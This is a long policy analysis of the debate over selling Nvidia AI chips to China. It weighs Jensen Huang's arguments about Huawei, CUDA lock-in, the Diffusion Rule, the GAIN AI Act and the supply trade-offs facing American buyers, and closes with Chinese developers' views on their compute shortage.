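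Huang assumes that once a country has enough chips to build a dangerous model, extra chips make little difference. He has a point about whether China can ever build one, and Patel granted it. But Patel, like Anthropic, was worried about how soon China would get such a model and how many copies it could run. Huang answered that America should always be first and always have more, which more or less concedes that the number of chips matters.

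Huang also said that America has 100 times as much compute as anywhere else. He was probably speaking loosely, since Patel had just mentioned estimates that put China's compute at a tenth of America's. Doubling China's compute would take chips equal to 1 per cent of America's stock on Huang's figure, or 10 per cent on the estimates Patel mentioned. A sale that is small by American standards could therefore change China's position a great deal, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that China has all it needs.

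Huang also argues that China's spare electricity can largely make up for its less efficient chips. Chinese factories can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, so they make AI chips with an older 7-nanometre process, and those chips do less work per watt. In his view, a Chinese company can install four or ten times as many. He called 7-nanometre chips "essentially Hopper" and said developers had trained most of today's models on Hopper. When Patel said Huawei's 910C chip has between a third and a half of the H200's performance, Huang replied that Chinese companies use twice as many.

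Cheap electricity makes inefficient chips more tolerable, but it doesn't help much with manufacturing the two or three of them needed to match each H200. Huang also told Patel that China has data centres "sitting completely empty, fully powered". If so, those buildings lack only chips, and an imported Nvidia chip could be put to use soon after it arrived. Satya Nadella had the opposite problem at Microsoft, with chips he couldn't plug in. China's energy is therefore a reason to expect exported chips to be especially useful there.

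Patel also raised the issue of memory, because Chinese chips use an older kind of high-bandwidth memory that may supply data at close to a tenth of the speed of the newest. Huang answered that engineers can connect many slower chips into one large computer, and that Huawei, as a networking company, is good at this. He added that clever design matters more than small transistors. He estimated that Blackwell does 50 times as much work as Hopper, although its transistors are only about 75 per cent better. On those figures, improvements other than transistors account for a factor of nearly 29 (50 ÷ 1.75).

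That number is a reason to doubt that China's factories will leave it hopelessly behind. But it gives Huang little support against Patel, because Nvidia's engineers produced most of the improvement, and Huawei's would have to produce a similar one before Chinese chips could replace American ones.

### If Nvidia doesn't sell, will Huawei?

Huang's best-known argument is that controls give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. In December 2025 he told President Trump and Republican senators that limits on Nvidia's sales would only benefit companies such as Huawei, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). The White House adopted the idea. *US approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China with conditions* (Frefield, Alper and colleagues, 2026) reported that officials led by Trump's AI adviser David Sacks argued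 that selling American chips to China would discourage Huawei and others from redoubling their efforts to catch up.

Some evidence supports this. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), Huang said that after Nvidia left the Chinese market, Huawei had a record year and five or six Chinese AI chip companies went public. Shares in one of them, Moore Threads, rose 500 per cent when they began trading in Shanghai, Korea JoongAng Daily reported.

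Huang claimed that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips are much better, but also that Chinese developers would do the same things without Nvidia's chips. Patel thought these claims conflicted. If Nvidia's chips are better, Patel said, selling them gives China more compute, and if Huawei can replace them, it is hard to see what China would lose without them.

Huang replied: "In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have." This answers the charge of contradiction, since buyers can prefer Nvidia's chips and still buy others when Nvidia's are unavailable, but it doesn't address the compute that Nvidia's sales would add. Huang first said that Nvidia's chips are better because they are easier to program, which would make them more convenient without making them more dangerous, though even then they would save Chinese researchers time. A moment later he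 accepted that the sales would also supply compute, saying "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?"

A simple example shows what he needs to be true. Suppose Nvidia sells China 100 units of computing power.

- If Chinese chipmakers would otherwise have sold another 100 units, the sale adds nothing to China's total and takes 100 units of business away from them.
- If they would have sold another 30, the sale adds 70 units and takes away 30.
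- If they would have sold no more than they do anyway, it adds 100 units and costs them nothing.

Huang's policy clearly succeeds in the first case and clearly fails in the third. Which case is closest to reality depends mainly on whether Chinese chipmakers are short of customers or factories. If Huawei can make more chips than it sells, losing a customer to Nvidia reduces its sales. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, the chips that customer would have bought go to the next company in the queue.

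Huang told Patel that China's chip industry has too much capacity, but he mostly meant mainstream chips, which China produces in huge numbers. Patel doubted that China could make enough advanced processors and memory. Anthropic cites a low estimate of Huawei's output, which also suggests a shortage of factories.

Frefield and colleagues reported that by January 2026 Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, which comes to about $54 billion. Buyers who expect rationing often order too much, so their real demand was probably lower, but companies with an equally good supply at home wouldn't place orders this large. Saif Khan, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, said two million H200s would match all the compute that a typical leading American AI company owned.

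The Chinese government's behaviour also supports Huang's argument. After Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing restricted imports. By November, about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, while several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Beijing would have had less reason to hold the chips back if it thought Nvidia's sales took nothing from Chinese chipmakers. After 2025, it may also have reasonably feared depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off at any time.

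But Beijing's restrictions also undermine the policy Huang recommends. He wants to sell China enough chips to keep Huawei small, and Beijing can block those sales even if Washington allows them. Huang told Stratechery that the restrictions didn't surprise him, because China naturally wants to develop its own technology. Dario Amodei cites the same ambition as a reason not to sell China chips. In a January 2026 post quoted in WSOC-TV's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, he wrote that China is determined to build its own chip industry one way or another, so selling it chips only gives it "a big boost" in the meantime.

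Huang's argument against the controls may have been right in 2022 but no longer hold in 2026. Before the controls, Nvidia had a very large share of the Chinese market, and developers there had little reason to try other chips. He told Patel that the controls had since accelerated China's chip industry and turned its developers towards domestic chips. If so, lifting the controls now won't restore the position Nvidia had in China in 2022.

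In the Los Angeles Times article *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025), Huang said China won't accept degraded chips and that Nvidia should offer the most competitive ones it can. This fits his argument, since a poor Nvidia chip won't keep a customer away from Huawei. It also means his policy works only if the sales add a lot of compute.

### Does Nvidia's software keep developers on American technology?

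Huang's other long-term worry is that programmers in China will build for Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. Developers like to write for the platform that the largest number of computers can run, which in AI is Nvidia's CUDA. Huang says half of the world's AI developers are in China, and that China contributes more open-weight models than any other country. He argues that as those models spread, they will run best on the chips their makers used, so models built on Huawei chips would give buyers in India, Africa and the Middle East a reason to choose Huawei over Nvidia. He told Patel that the day DeepSeek releases a model on Huawei first would be "a horrible outcome for our nation".

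Patel replied that American companies already move their models between chips. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The five largest cloud companies, which he said provide 60 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, can afford to write their own low-level code. OpenAI has its own programming language, Triton, which works with other makers' chips. Huang answered that changing chips takes a lot of work and doesn't make the models run better.

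Lock-in is strong for small developers and fairly weak for the largest. Anthropic can spend heavily on engineers because it spends billions on chips. The founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *AMD, MU, SKHY, AVGO*, says Anthropic uses a greater variety of chips than any other company in the world. A start-up in Jakarta can't spend that much on engineers and will use whatever its cloud provider offers. Much of China's demand comes from companies the size of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which weakens Huang's argument.

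Small developers abroad don't necessarily need to adapt a Chinese model themselves, because someone else can do it once for everybody. Nvidia already does this kind of work. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that in December 2025 the company advertised a tenfold improvement in the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on its Blackwell servers. A model built for Huawei's chips would be harder for Nvidia's engineers to adapt, but Patel said he believed they could do it, and Huang said, "We're going to do our best."

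Lock-in also makes export controls more effective at first. If leaving CUDA is as hard as Huang says, Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips lose computing power and also have to rewrite their software. Once they have rewritten it for Huawei's chips, they have little reason to return to Nvidia and can't easily leave Huawei. Huang's position is coherent if he is arguing that controls give America a few years' advantage but may lose it a market for good.

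Patel cared more about those few years, when he expected AI to become capable of serious cyberattacks. Huang said that if those years were so critical, it was all the more important for the world's AI to run on American technology. Patel asked how that would stop anyone from launching an attack, and Huang replied, "There's no guarantee either way." This was the weakest part of Huang's case. Nvidia may well want a Chinese developer to use its chips, but an attack would do the same damage whether or not it ran on them.

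### Cars, phones and telephone networks

Patel tested the claim about lock-in with two American products that had sold very well in China for years, Tesla's cars and Apple's iPhones. Neither locked the country in, and Chinese companies now dominate both markets. Huang objected, "We are not a car." Drivers can change brands easily, he said, but computing systems are hard to replace. He cited x86, the design used in most personal computers since the 1980s.

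Huang is right about cars. His example of x86 is also good, since he told Stratechery that all of Nvidia's own workstations still use it. But he didn't answer Patel on phones, which are much more like AI chips. Phones depend on an operating system and on developers who write for it, and Chinese brands still overtook Apple.

The phone market offers Huang some supporting evidence that he didn't use. Most Chinese brands run Android, which Google develops, so an American company kept a place in their phones even when it lost the sale of the phone. Huawei turned to its own system, HarmonyOS, after Washington cut it off from Google's services in 2019. Huang fears a similar shift away from CUDA. But the switch took Huawei years, and most phone makers didn't follow.

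Huang told Patel that policies like the ones Patel favoured had driven the American telecommunications industry out of most of the world, though he didn't say which policies he meant. In December he warned Congress against repeating the mistake America had made with 5G, the current generation of mobile networks. Huawei's success shows how much influence a country can gain by supplying equipment that others find expensive to remove, but it is a poor example of the damage that export controls do. Lucent, a major American maker of telephone equipment, merged with France's Alcatel in 2006, long before Washington imposed its restrictions on Huawei.

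### Should every layer win?

Huang often describes the technology stack as a five-layer cake and says America should try to win every layer. He asked Patel why anyone would make chipmakers give up a huge market to benefit model developers. At one point he said the country was doing this to benefit a single company. He didn't name Anthropic, but the conversation had been almost entirely about it.

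This is a reasonable complaint against people who want controls so that American AI companies will earn more, but it doesn't answer people who fear an attack. Patel compared chips to enriched uranium, which can fuel a power station or a bomb, and pointed out that America doesn't want to export uranium even though it has more nuclear weapons than anyone else. Huang called this "a lousy analogy" because China can make chips itself, and said the same logic would apply to ordinary processors, memory chips and electricity. Patel answered that the United States does restrict the tools for making the most advanced memory.

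A gain in one layer can also hurt another. When Nvidia sells chips to a Chinese developer, American chipmaking gains, but American model companies can lose business because the developer can then win more of the American customers who already use cheap Chinese models. A government that wants to win every layer will sometimes have to choose between them, and Huang's cake analogy provides no basis for choosing.

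Chipmakers also object to losing revenue. In 2025 Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion and complained that it was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", WSOC-TV reports. Nvidia also argues that sales to China support American jobs. Losing the Chinese market doesn't seriously threaten Nvidia's research at the moment, though a loss of that size normally would, because chipmakers spend much of what they earn on designing the next generation of chips. Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion in the three months to October 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, which is more than Huang's figure for the entire Chinese market. Huawei and its smaller rivals need $50 billion much more than Nvidia does. Nvidia's sales to China would therefore matter mainly for what they took away from Chinese chipmakers, which again depends on how many customers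 those companies would lose.

Huang also says American influence is at stake. In his December statement to the House, printed in CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*, he argued that if the world runs on American technology, the US government has more power over who gets the best of that technology. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, made the same point by comparing Nvidia to a drug dealer that wants to get China hooked and then have power over it.

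Selling chips to China gives Washington leverage only if it is willing to cut off the supply with export controls. But the more credible that threat is, the more reason China has to buy from Huawei. The US government showed in April 2025 that it could stop H20 sales overnight. It is therefore difficult for Huang to promise senators leverage while also promising Chinese customers a reliable supply.

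### The fight over the Diffusion Rule

Cloud companies joined the opposition when the Biden administration proposed the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions, and to export some of the most powerful closed models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) puts the threshold for models at 10^26 computing operations in training. Fortune (2025) noted that the restrictions applied to friendly countries such as Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel.

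Oracle, which runs data centres around the world, opposed the proposal in the most colourful terms. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, its executive vice-president, Ken Glueck (2024), wrote that the proposal had replaced the Clipper Chip, a 1990s plan to give officials a way into encrypted telephone calls, as the worst government technology idea in history. He said it was guaranteed to cede most of the world's advanced AI projects to China, and would help foreign chip designers and endanger America's lead in cloud computing. Two weeks later, in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025) called it "wildly overbroad" and predicted it would be among the most destructive measures ever to hit American technology companies.

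Nvidia was similarly critical. Its head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the rule a "regulatory morass" of more than 200 pages that officials had drafted in secret. By contrast, Nvidia's statement praised the first Trump administration for letting American industry compete without compromising national security. Microsoft also lobbied against the rule, according to a New York Times report cited by Fortune (2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, warned of "unintended and lasting damage" from "ceding strategic markets to our competitors", in a statement quoted by TecEx.

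None of this is an argument for selling chips to China. In February 2025, Glueck (2025) wrote in *America Last?* that there was "no daylight" between the technology industry and the so-called China hawks about the importance of beating China in AI. Someone can consistently want to ban all chip sales to China but still oppose the Diffusion Rule, which only requires believing that Polish data centres are no great danger. Supporting sales to China requires believing that the chips add little to what China already has, or that the benefits outweigh the military risk.

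Oracle's prediction that China would take over these markets was premature, because Huawei would have needed many chips to export and was struggling to match Nvidia even at home. But the rule's opponents were right to worry, since a government that America has just put in the second tier has good reason to look for another supplier over the next ten years.

The Biden administration also had reason to worry, since data centres in South-East Asia did rent American chips to Chinese companies. But the November 2026 rental rule targets those customers directly, which suggests that the US government could have done so earlier without limiting how many chips Poland could buy.

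According to Korea JoongAng Daily, AMD agrees with Nvidia that tighter controls could speed up China's efforts to build a fully domestic chip industry, but it has been much less vocal about it. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said in December 2025 that AMD had licences for some sales to China and was prepared to pay the US government its share. In May 2026 she met China's vice-premier, promised to expand AMD's operations and investment there, and called the country "the world's most dynamic AI ecosystem", according to Tom's Hardware's *Lisa Su meets China's vice premier during China visit*. AMD has less use for Huang's argument about developers, because it wins customers when they find it easy to leave CUDA.

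### Nvidia's change of tone

Nvidia's public position shifted in November 2026, during the scandal over Huang's relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's customers. On 17 November, while Huang was out of office, Colette Kress announced, without giving a reason, that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. These sales had brought in $2.4 billion in the previous quarter, about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, and Beijing was already blocking most of the imports, so Nvidia gave up little by stopping them.

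On 30 November, a week after Huang's return and a day before he was due to answer questions in the House, Nvidia said it would also require neoclouds outside the United States to use software that reports where their chips are. It also backed efforts in Congress to write the new rental rule into law. It said it was confident that Congress and the administration would set "appropriate limits" on exports to countries of concern, including which chips and how many, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*.

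Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling* called this a major policy shift for Huang, while WSOC-TV reported that he was "doubling down" on his case for selling to China. Each description fits part of what he said. Huang had claimed to support export controls before, telling reporters in December 2025 that American companies should have "the best and the most and first". Supporting the rental rule goes further, and it could cost Nvidia substantial revenue because overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies can buy chips that Nvidia isn't allowed to sell in China. Nvidia conceded much less on direct sales. It named no chip it thought Congress should ban, and it has to obey whatever limits Congress sets anyway.

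In his statement to the House on 1 December, Huang repeated his main argument that restrictions on American suppliers can give Huawei "a protected home market" in which to grow and develop rival standards. But he admitted that access to advanced technology "carries risks" and that national security must set the boundaries. When Patel had asked him in April to acknowledge that more chips could help China build a dangerous model sooner, he had answered by describing the drawbacks of leaving the market.

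Two days later, Huang left the passages on Huawei and 5G out of his opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the full text in CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*. He still said that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure uses American technology, but he also told senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". Under questioning, he said "I need to be more careful" and acknowledged for the first time that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China, The Irish Times' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces bruising US Senate hearing* (2026) reported.

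Jensen Huang explained that he had missed the danger because Nvidia started as a video game company, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Several senators didn't believe him, and his earlier interviews give them good reason. In March 2026 he told Stratechery that keeping American technology in China was probably the most important geopolitical question for the American technology industry, and that he had been consistent about it from the beginning. He had therefore thought about geopolitics for years, though mostly as a reason to sell. His admission is more believable if he meant only that he had underestimated how China might get restricted chips, which the next sentence of his Senate statement describes.

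## Do chips sold to China come at the expense of American buyers?

Sales of older chips that Nvidia already has in stock probably have little effect on American buyers. While supply is short, making new chips for China is more likely to hurt them, because it uses factory capacity and memory that could go into better chips for Americans. In 2025 the Senate tried to write into law a test of whether chip sales to China come at American buyers' expense.

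### The GAIN AI Act

The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would have given American customers first refusal on advanced data-centre chips before a company could sell them to China. A chipmaker that wanted an export licence would have had to offer the chips publicly and give Americans at least 15 business days to ask for them. Anyone who asked would then have had another 15 business days to take real steps towards buying. The chipmaker would also have had to certify that it wasn't giving foreigners better prices or terms.

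First refusal alone wouldn't have stopped many sales, since an American who is waiting for a Blackwell has little reason to buy an H20. The bill's condition on backlogs was much stricter. The seller had to have no overdue American orders for the chip, or for a comparable chip that used a "substantially similar production process, infrastructure, or supply", and had to foresee none over the next 12 months. A backlog of American orders for Blackwells could therefore have blocked a sale of H200s to China even if no American wanted an H200.

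How often that would have happened depends on which orders counted as overdue. The bill counted only orders that the seller couldn't fill within normal commercial lead times, and it didn't say how long those are. The policy analyst Paul Triolo, cited in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, thought that waits of several months might be normal for advanced GPUs. If so, a long queue might not have counted as a backlog under the bill.

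Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren led the bill in the Senate. Microsoft supported it publicly, Amazon supported it in private talks with Senate staff, and Anthropic also supported it. All three companies need huge numbers of chips. Microsoft and Amazon also stood to gain from a clause that let "trusted" American companies send chips to their own data centres in most countries without a licence, as long as they kept most of their computing power in the United States.

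Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association lobbied against the bill. Nvidia called it an attempt "to solve a problem that does not exist" and said it would restrict competition worldwide. The objection about worldwide competition fits an early draft better than the later text. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* described that draft as putting Americans ahead of customers in allied countries as well as China. The White House adviser David Sacks wanted Congress to drop the measure because he thought keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips mattered more than limiting sales.

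The Senate passed its defence bill, which included the GAIN AI Act, on 9 October 2025, according to Mondaq. The House version didn't include the Act, as Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* noted, and congressional leaders left it out of the final text in December.

A month later, BIS put a similar test into its H200 rule, which requires exporters to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity. But exporters don't have to offer the chips publicly, so an American buyer may never learn that they were available. The test also protects only customers who will use the chips in the United States. BIS didn't explain how to determine whether a sale diverts capacity. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank IFP, proposed a method, and its figures are the best public evidence on the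 question.

### Does every chip have a waiting buyer?

Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Transformer that many more customers had wanted Nvidia's chips since 2022 than TSMC could supply. Without the export controls, he argued, every chip Nvidia sold to China would therefore "have come at the expense of customers elsewhere", mainly in America.

Allen (2025), in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, similarly argued that controls on chipmaking tools changed who bought which machines without reducing total demand. In support, he quoted ASML's finance chief, who said the company forecasts its sales from world demand for silicon wafers and doesn't care which country makes them.

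Nvidia replied that the H20 was a separate product from the chips it sells to Americans and that "selling H20 has no impact on our ability to supply other Nvidia products".

For chips already in stock, the evidence supports Nvidia's position that sales to China don't come at the expense of American buyers. When the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia warned of a $5.5 billion charge, which it would not have expected if Americans had been eager to buy those chips. IFP found a similar pattern with the H100 and H200, which are better Hopper chips. Their recorded sales fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, and Nvidia ended that year with a reported 700,000 H200s in stock.

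Hoppers already in data centres were nonetheless fully booked, and the median price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00 during 2025. A cloud company with limited electricity will keep renting out its old chips even though it would rather fill any new space with Blackwells.

Whether sales to China come at the expense of American buyers also depends on price. Chinese customers reportedly ordered H200s at about $27,000 each, while American online sellers charged $30,000 to $34,000 and some large buyers paid as little as $17,000 to $19,000. An American who would have paid $27,000 but faced a price of $32,000 lost out to China, but only Nvidia knows how many such customers there were.

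Nvidia's reply is much weaker for chips it hasn't made yet. In July 2025 Nvidia ordered 300,000 new H20s from TSMC, on top of the 600,000 to 700,000 it already had, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips from TSMC due to robust China demand*. The new chips needed wafers, memory and packaging, and Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told Transformer that Nvidia could in theory use the same factories to make more Blackwell chips for American buyers.

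### Which chips compete for the same inputs?

Besides a processor and high-bandwidth memory, an AI chip needs advanced packaging, which joins the two. TSMC's packaging process is called CoWoS and comes in several versions. IFP compared these inputs for the H200 and the chips that American companies want most:

| | H200 | B200 (Blackwell) | Rubin | Google's TPU v7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Processor wafers** | 4 nm | Improved 4 nm | 3 nm | 3 nm |
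| **Memory** | HBM3e, 8 layers | HBM3e, 8 layers | HBM4 | HBM3e, 8 layers |
| **Packaging** | CoWoS-S | CoWoS-L | CoWoS-L | CoWoS-S |

The H200 and B200 compete most directly for memory, because Nvidia can put the same stacks into either chip. Google's TPU needs the same memory and packaging as the H200, but TSMC and the memory makers would have to shift supplies between Nvidia and Google.

H200s and Rubins have no finished part in common, so an H200 order can't delay a Rubin in the short term. Over a longer period, the two chips compete for manufacturing equipment. TSMC says its advanced processes share 85 to 90 per cent of their tools, and it has been converting older lines to 3 nm. SK Hynix and Micron, which supply close to 80 per cent of high-bandwidth memory, make the layers for HBM3e and HBM4 with the same processes. Samsung uses a separate process for HBM4, so the two types of memory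 compete less for its equipment.

Chips for Chinese and American buyers compete for shared inputs only if those inputs are scarce. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive said that demand for 3 nm wafers was three times what the company could make. All three memory makers had sold their 2026 output in advance.

Nvidia made about 250,000 new H200s in early 2026, then reportedly stopped in March while it waited for Beijing to approve imports, and moved the capacity to Rubin. The move is further evidence that the two products are not as separate as Nvidia had suggested.

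### What 100,000 H200s cost

Suppose Nvidia makes 100,000 new H200s for China, and memory is the only thing limiting production. IFP's calculation then goes as follows:

- Each H200 uses six stacks of memory, so the shipment needs 600,000.
- Each B200 uses eight, so the same memory would have gone into 75,000 B200s.
- An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and a B200 about 4,500 trillion. China gains 198 quintillion operations a second, and Nvidia's other customers lose 338 quintillion.

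The loss is 1.7 times the gain. IFP describes this as a loss to the United States and treats 75,000 as the maximum number of delayed B200s, but both claims should be interpreted with some caution.

Only about three quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. If Americans would have bought the same share of the missing B200s, they lose about 56,000 of them, and their loss falls to 1.3 times China's gain.

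The result also changes if processor wafers are scarcer than memory. A B200 contains two processor dies, each about the size of the H200's single die, so 100,000 H200s would displace only 50,000 B200s. If three quarters of those would have gone to American buyers, America loses about 0.85 times as much computing power as China gains. IFP estimates the ratio could reach nearly 2.6 if the H200s displaced Microsoft's Maia 200 chips instead.

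Packaging capacity is another uncertainty. IFP reported that TSMC's packaging lines were full until at least the middle of 2026, but Jensen Huang told Patel in April that the shortage had largely eased. Amkor, an American company, was packaging most of the H200s for China, and nobody outside the industry knows how much spare capacity it had.

It is plausible but not well established that America loses more computing power than China gains. There is good evidence that making new H200s for China delays better chips for Americans in 2026, but this would stop being true if the shortages ended.

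### Who waits for a chip?

Huang told Patel that Nvidia doesn't sell scarce chips to the highest bidder: "We never do that." Customers submit forecasts and then place purchase orders, which Nvidia fills on a first come, first served basis. If a customer's data centre isn't ready, Nvidia may serve someone else first. Huang thinks raising prices when demand jumps is bad business, because customers need to be able to rely on the price he quoted.

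Nvidia's prices respond to costs, but it has mostly kept agreed prices for existing orders. In November 2026 it said it was absorbing higher component costs to honour those prices, and it expected its gross margin to fall from 74.8 per cent to 71 or 72 per cent as a result. Tom's Hardware reported that it also plans new prices for the fiscal year that starts in early 2027.

This system favours companies that can plan early and already have buildings and electricity. A start-up that orders chips in June has to wait behind a cloud company that ordered in January, even if the start-up would pay twice as much. It can rent chips from cloud companies in the meantime, but they don't promise to keep rents steady. Part of the money Nvidia gives up by not raising its prices therefore goes to the customers at the front of its queue. The investor Tomasz Tunguz told Observer that cloud companies were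 earning more from Nvidia's chips than most people would have expected.

The exception for customers who aren't ready also gives Nvidia some discretion. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer that AI companies were afraid to support the GAIN AI Act publicly because Nvidia "can move you to the back of the line". Huang denies playing favourites. But fear alone could keep customers quiet, so their silence is poor evidence that they were happy with the supply.

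Huang's rule determines when an American company gets its Blackwells, but not how many Nvidia makes. Nvidia decides how to divide its memory supply between H200s and B200s before it fills orders for either. An American company could be first in line for a B200 and still wait longer because of a Chinese order for H200s. Huang told Patel that American labs get the first chance to buy Nvidia's best technology, which sounds like the right of first refusal in the GAIN AI Act. The bill's backlog test went further because it covered how Nvidia divides supply between products.

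### Why does a sold-out company want another market?

Nvidia had a clear reason to sell China the chips it already had in stock. American buyers had mostly moved on to Blackwell, and 700,000 H200s at $27,000 each are worth $18.9 billion. For new chips, it seems odd that Huang spent so much effort on winning back China if Nvidia can sell everything it makes to American buyers.

Sales of newly made H200s to China are harder to explain. A shipment of 100,000 brings in $2.7 billion. Nvidia could use the same memory to make 75,000 B200s, which would bring in as much at $36,000 each, a price within Allen's range of $25,000 to $60,000 for leading AI chips. If Nvidia had to bear Washington's 25 per cent fee itself, the B200s would only need to sell for $27,000 each to match its earnings from the H200s. Nvidia would therefore probably have earned at least as much by making B200s and selling them in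 America.

Spare factory capacity doesn't solve this, because the H200s come from TSMC's busy lines. Patel asked whether Nvidia might make improved versions of its old chips on TSMC's less busy 7 nm lines. Huang said the research would cost too much, and that he would do it only if the industry could never expand its newer lines.

A second market could still increase Nvidia's profits in the short run. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) argued that when supply is limited, Chinese demand "competes directly with existing customers" and might let Nvidia raise its average prices enough to cover the fee. Huang's refusal to hold auctions limits this effect but doesn't remove it, because Nvidia can factor a longer queue into next year's prices.

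A large Chinese market could also protect Nvidia if American spending falls. If Huang is right that chip shortages are short-lived, supply could catch up with demand by about 2029, and Nvidia has already promised its suppliers $92 billion for the fiscal year ending that January. But Nvidia can't rely on sales to China, because either Washington or Beijing can stop them, and it would need permission to sell something much newer than an H200.

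Huang probably wants to sell to China mainly to compete with Huawei. Giving up a little revenue now would be worth it to Nvidia if it kept Chinese developers on its software for another decade. This is a coherent business strategy, but it would also make American customers wait longer for their chips.

Nvidia's Colette Kress came close to accepting Allen's argument in November 2026. The investment bank Jefferies had forecast that the new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Kress said the limits would not affect total revenue because of backlogged demand for chips such as Rubin, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If she's right, every chip that data centres renting to Chinese companies would have bought will go to other customers, who have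 been waiting behind them until now.

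## What do Chinese AI companies say about chips, and what do they buy?

Leading Chinese developers mostly say they are short of computing power, and their recent orders support this. They would buy many more Nvidia chips if the US and Chinese governments let them. But since the summer of 2025, China has blocked most of the sales that the US allowed, and Chinese companies have rented better chips abroad than they could legally import.

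### The developers who blame chips

At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American compute might be 10 to 100 times China's, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). He added that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their compute into research on the next generation of models, while his own team used most of its compute just to deliver what it had to.

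This makes the gap in research compute much wider than the gap in total compute. Suppose two companies each need 80 units of compute to serve their customers. If one has 100 units and the other has 1,000, they have 20 and 920 left for research, so a tenfold advantage in total compute becomes a 46-fold advantage in research compute. Anthropic, which spends at least 66 per cent of its compute bill on its own work, resembles the company with more compute.

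Lin put the chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years at 20 per cent, which he called very optimistic. A developer whose models lag has a motive to blame chips, but Lin also said that rich companies waste GPUs on models nobody needs, and that poor ones have to make their algorithms and hardware work well together. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the second claim. It found that Chinese researchers put more emphasis on methods that save compute after the 2022 controls. Lin also described a missed opportunity unrelated to US policy. In 2021 Alibaba's chip designers asked him what AI models would look like in three years' time, because they needed that long to produce a chip, and he couldn't tell them.

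The strongest statement about chips appears in minutes of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors, which spread online in July 2026 and may not be genuine. In them, Liang says that all the differences in talent, models and applications "can be attributed to differences in computing power resources", according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Neither he nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes. Days later, DeepSeek suspended its second round of fundraising, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). His frustration makes it more likely that the minutes are roughly accurate, though fake minutes might have frustrated him just as much.

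If the minutes are real, Liang was speaking to people whose money he wanted. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in that first round, and one of the investors was a state fund for AI. A lack of chips is a convenient reason to give investors for being behind, because money can partly fix it. On the other hand, Liang put up 40 per cent of the round himself, according to Momentum Works (2026). He had also complained in a July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translated, that DeepSeek's problem was the chip bans, not money. That was almost two years before he took any outside money. In the minutes he also says that China invests less capital in AI than America does.

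### Other explanations, and Huawei's

Some speakers at the Beijing conference put less emphasis on chips. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, agreed that China needs better lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and better software for its own chips. But he thought the bigger problem was that too few people in China will take on research that might fail. He said Chinese teams can reproduce a method within months, with very few GPUs, once someone else has proved that it works.

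Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, argued that scaling AI requires giving models "taste" as well as more computing power (Caixin Global, 2026). His engineers had doubled what their model learned from each token of training data, which helps a company that can't double its number of chips. Days after Zhipu went public, its founder, Tang Jie, warned that America's lead might be growing and said that Chinese developers release open models partly to make themselves feel good.

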